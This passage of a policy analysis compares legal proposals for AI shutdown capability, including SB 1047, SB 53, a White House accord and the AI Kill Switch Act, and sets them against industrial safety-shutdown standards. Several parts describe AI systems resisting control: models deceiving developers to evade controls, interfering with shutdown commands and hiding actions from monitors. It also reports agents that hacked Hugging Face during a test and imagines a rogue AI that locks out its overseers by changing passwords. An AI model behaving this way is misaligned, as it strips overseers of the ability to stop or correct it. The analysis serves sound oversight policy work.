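California's Senate Bill 1047 would have gone further for the largest models. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training such models.

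The bill required yearly outside audits but no periodic shutdown test, and it did not require the switch to be separate from the model's other software. It left the switch with the developer, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* describes it as the most direct attempt to legislate kill switches that governments could use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

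A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which dropped both the shutdown duty and the yearly audits. It kept written safety plans, which the largest developers must publish, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on safety plans and incident reports.

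*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. If so, other governments may copy a regulatory system in which failures are reported but the means of stopping them are not tested.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

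- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

None of the four requires the companies to be able to shut a model down. The companies promise to monitor their models and fix the problems they find. That might include stopping a model, but the accord does not require it.

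The deadlines the companies accepted in December do not mention shutdown either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

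The standards could still cover shutdown. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the December meeting, says that officials and companies have yet to define the "key areas" the controls must monitor. The accord is voluntary, like the industry pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit that TechRound mentions. It addresses who judges the controls better than most AI rules do, but it does not yet include a stop function for the auditor to assess.

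### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most explicit proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

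The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes interfering with a shutdown command and hiding an action from a monitor, so the department could issue an order even if no large-scale harm has occurred.

The definition leaves out events during structured testing, so it may not cover the best-known unauthorized hack by AI models, the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) cites such hacks as a reason to pass the bill this year. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the department could reply that the agents had left the test once they attacked somebody else's computers.

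The bill would also require the department to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving users in this way is a handoff to a reversionary controller. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as well.

The bill's weakest point is that it doesn't require a company to test the switch before an order is issued, so the first demanding check could come during the emergency. After an order, the department would use audits, data from the system or inspections to verify that the company had obeyed. The bill also excuses a technical defect that the company fixes within 30 days of discovering it. This allowance matters little by itself, because at the valve's failure rate of 0.02 a year, 30 days of repair after each failure would add only about 0.0016 to the average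 probability of failure on demand. The larger risk is that nobody looks for the defect. The department might add testing through the rules it would write each year, or through the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish.

The bill was still pending in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations to verify safety. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would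 wait 18 months. The government might therefore be able to order a stop well before there is a system for checking that the stop works.

| Rule | Separate stop function? | Test on demand? | Who judges? | False activations reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, process plants | Yes, enough to protect it from control failures | Yes, at set intervals | Independent assessors | Owner sets a limit; no public count |
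| ASTM F3269, aircraft | Yes, a trusted monitor and backup | Verification before use | Aviation authority, if it accepts the practice | No reporting scheme |
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Only if other evidence is insufficient | Depends on the design | EASA | No specific count |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No specific stop test | Often the provider | Only if a serious incident follows |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No periodic stop test | Outside auditor | No |
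| SB 53 | No stop duty | No | No required audit | No |
| White House accord | No stop duty | Checks of controls in general | Internal team, auditor and board | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | No | Only a check after an order | Homeland Security | Government orders go to Congress; companies' own false stops do not |

### The dispute over a mandatory switch

For models that run on a company's own servers, the basic ability to stop seems easy to provide, because the company already controls the computers and accounts. Anthropic showed this when it withdrew two models from everyone after the government order of June 2026. The withdrawal was probably the closest thing yet to a full-scale test of a commercial off switch, but cutting off customers does not show that a company could stop an agent that was working against the shutdown.

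Regular testing would cost more because a complete test interrupts service. Process plants face the same problem with shutdown valves, and some partly solve it by moving a valve only partway. An AI company could likewise stop one group of servers at a time. This would miss faults that appear only when everything must stop together, so the company would still need an occasional full test or a good argument for not running one.

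Open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download the *weights*, the numbers that determine how such a model behaves, and run a copy that its developer cannot control. A law that required a working switch for every copy would in practice ban the release of weights. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, and exempts personal, academic and noncommercial use. Both approaches avoid requiring the impossible, but they do not cover downloaded copies.

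The strongest objection concerns wrongful shutdown. If *p* is the chance that an emergency is real, *L* the harm a shutdown would prevent and *K* the cost of shutting down, an order is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose a shutdown would cost users $50 million. To justify it, officials would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the emergency was real if the expected damage was $100 million, the bill's threshold, but only half a percent sure if it was $10 billion. If slowing the model cost only $5 million and prevented as much harm, the requirement for the $100 million case would fall to 5 percent. This is a good reason to build several levels of response, although officials in a hurry would not know any of these numbers well.

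A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company had an answer, unless a court intervened sooner.

Even if the bill were rejected, the government could still force such a shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order, issued under export control law, showed that the government has a great deal of power but no coherent standard for using it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, similarly finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bill addresses some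 of these questions by naming the official, listing the incidents and allowing appeals.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejects AI kill switches as bad policy inspired by science fiction. It describes a hypothetical rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out anyone trying to stop it. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, but one with its own power supply and credentials, on equipment the AI could not reach, might still work. Neither Article 14 nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires such a switch.
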